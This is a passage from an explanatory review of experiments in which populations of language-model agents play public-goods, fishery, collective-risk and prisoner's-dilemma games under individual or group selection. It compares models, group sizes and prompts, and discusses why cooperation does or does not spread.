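| Public goods | Exploitative | 20% | Exploitative | 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative | 52% | Exploitative | 20% |
| Fishery | Collective | 73% | Exploitative | 5% |

In each condition, the same attitude finished ahead in all 100 runs. In groups of 64, exploitative strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 took over the public-goods game in 14 generations on average. In groups of four, no combination reached 75%, so the table shows only which attitude led after 200 generations.

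Outcomes were worst in large groups and where cooperators got little in return. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a unit in a group of 64. Hamilton's result for random groups predicts that such contributions will decline unless players can make them conditional on what others do.

The fishery rewards restraint more. If all players take the modest share, the stock recovers fully and each collects 40 units over the game. If all take double, each gets 4 units in the first round and nothing afterwards. If only one player in a group of four takes double, that player collects about 46 units, while the others get 23 each. In a group of 64, a lone player who takes double collects about 79, because one player hardly affects the stock.

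Willis and colleagues attribute the cooperative result in small fishing groups partly to group selection. Some groups of four consist entirely of collective users by chance, earn far more than the others and supply many of the choices that users copy. When half of all users are collective, about one group of four in 16 is entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 is. This is group selection in the MLS1 sense, as in Wilson's trait-groups. Restraint may also have benefited the individual, because a greedy player ends up with about 7 units instead of 40 if the three companions react by taking double from the second round onwards. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

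The simulated users also see one another's payoffs and switch freely. Willis and colleagues note that real users have brand loyalties and switching costs, so the runs indicate a risk but do not predict how a real market would behave.

### Newer and older models

Willis and colleagues conclude that newer models tend to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when users put their own gain first. In the fishery, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT 5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most users asked for collective strategies. Groups using the older Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b did better.

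Age is not the only difference between these models, because the newer ones also reason at length before answering. DeepSeek R1 does this too, and it produced good outcomes in the public-goods game even when every user asked for exploitation. Mistral's collective and exploitative programs were nearly indistinguishable. Mistral's better results therefore partly reflect a failure to follow instructions, and developers could not rely on that failure as a form of restraint.

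The result also depends on the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where strategies spread through a population according to their own payoffs and no groups compete. Cooperative strategies had the advantage in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A likely reason for the contrast is that a player with one partner can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, whereas withholding a contribution in a group of 64 also hurts the other cooperators.

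### One group or many

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had five models play a collective-risk game in groups of six. Each player has 40 units and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a given probability. The study measured payoffs in real games, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied the model choice of those with higher individual payoffs.

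In a population of six agents, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. In larger populations that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

An example shows why. Suppose the risk is 90% and five players contribute 20 each, but the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target, so the five can expect to keep 2.0 units each and the sixth 2.2. In a population of six, the low contributor therefore does best. In a population of 30 where everyone else contributes 20, most fair-sharers are in groups without the low contributor and keep 20 units each. The average across all fair-sharers is 16.9, while the low contributor still gets 2.2.

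The larger population therefore adds between-group selection, although the rule still copies individuals. (A larger population also changes the role of chance, so group comparison may not explain the whole effect.)

A model's success also depends on which others are present. *CoopEval* (2026) started with equal shares of several models and increased the shares of those with higher payoffs. Qwen-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial mixture but finished second from last, possibly because it had done well against models that soon disappeared. Again, scores were individual, and the trait that spread was the choice of model.

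### Networks, norms and moral types

Limiting who meets whom can create local differences without fixed groups. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks. Over 100 generations, a program copied and mutated the agents' prompts, measuring fitness for each agent individually. Cooperation persisted throughout. It was highest in networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few, and fluctuated widely where every agent was connected to every other or to a single central agent. Prompts in Hindi drifted towards defection, while those in French were the most volatile. The payoffs were the same in every language, so these differences probably came from how the model wrote and interpreted the prompts.

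Agents can also coordinate by agreeing on a norm. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, describes a fishery in which agents see how much others earn, may punish them, and vote on a shared rule for the next round. The program does not copy strategies, and success influences behaviour only through what agents read about their peers. The researchers compare separate societies that never compete with each other.

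Societies with neither voting nor information about successful peers lasted an average of 16.2 rounds out of a possible 50. Adding only information about peers raised the average to 17.6, and adding only voting raised it to 27.1. Information about peers may have helped so little because agents that imitate the top earners may be imitating those who overfish.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates eight agents that hunt, gather, share food, fight and reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's moral type, without mutation, as part of their prompt. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who share their concern, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents about themselves. Each agent's survival and reproduction depend on its own health points, and groups are not selected separately.

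Over 20 runs in four settings, universal agents survived to the end in 12 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. When agents could not see one another's types, universal agents survived in all four runs and selfish agents in none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival. However, they defined selfish agents as giving no care to their offspring, and newborns in this world usually need food from a parent. Selfish lineages might have failed for that reason even if helping non-relatives had no benefit. Each type also started with only two agents, so chance could easily eliminate a whole type.

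### Selecting whole groups of language-model agents

Programs that select whole groups mostly give the members a shared goal. *EvoMAS* (2026) evolves complete multi-agent systems, including the agents' prompts, the models they use and the connections between them. It picks parent systems for a task, then changes one kind of component in 80% of steps and combines parents in the rest. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) turns a parent group into an offspring group of the same size. Test results guide the changes, and each agent revises its own code using the experience of all the parents. In both, whole groups reproduce, but no member gains by letting the others do the work.

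A population of models can evolve without being divided into groups. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) merge and mutate the weights of up to 40 models and keep those that perform best on a task. This method selects individual models for a common purpose, so it cannot show whether free-riding would spread.

Other experiments have rivalry between groups but no selection. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, divided six agents into two teams that competed for the higher total score in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Two of three models cooperated most when agents played repeatedly with teammates as well as against the rival team. The agents did not reproduce, and those in the team conditions had instructions to seek the highest group score. The change in cooperation may therefore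 be a response to the instructions, much as an agent trained on a shared reward responds to that reward.

The experiment most like Wade's work with beetles is one that Huynh and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work. Prompts that evolved under individual selection came to favor defection, while those that evolved under group selection stayed prosocial. Multilevel selection theory predicts this difference. How much the result supports the theory depends on whether the groups stayed together, whether the program copied them whole and how the prompts changed without selection. A single result of this kind is weak evidence compared with the many runs that select individuals.

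### Cooperation already in the model

Language models are trained on text that discusses these games. *CoopEval* suggests that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it is over-represented in their training data. If a model's first strategy is a textbook solution, selection may only be choosing among answers learned in training.

Experimenters have tried to make the games harder for models to recognise. Tonini and Galke called the two moves "action_a" and "action_b", and Gupta and colleagues withheld the formula that links actions to payoffs. Neither precaution removes the habits a model acquired in training.

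Huynh and colleagues tested five models and found that four contributed even when the risk of catastrophe was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these contributions in most cases. Several models correctly identified which choice paid better at a given risk, yet hardly changed what they contributed. Their cooperation was therefore largely a default that the prompt could shift, rather than a response to the payoffs.
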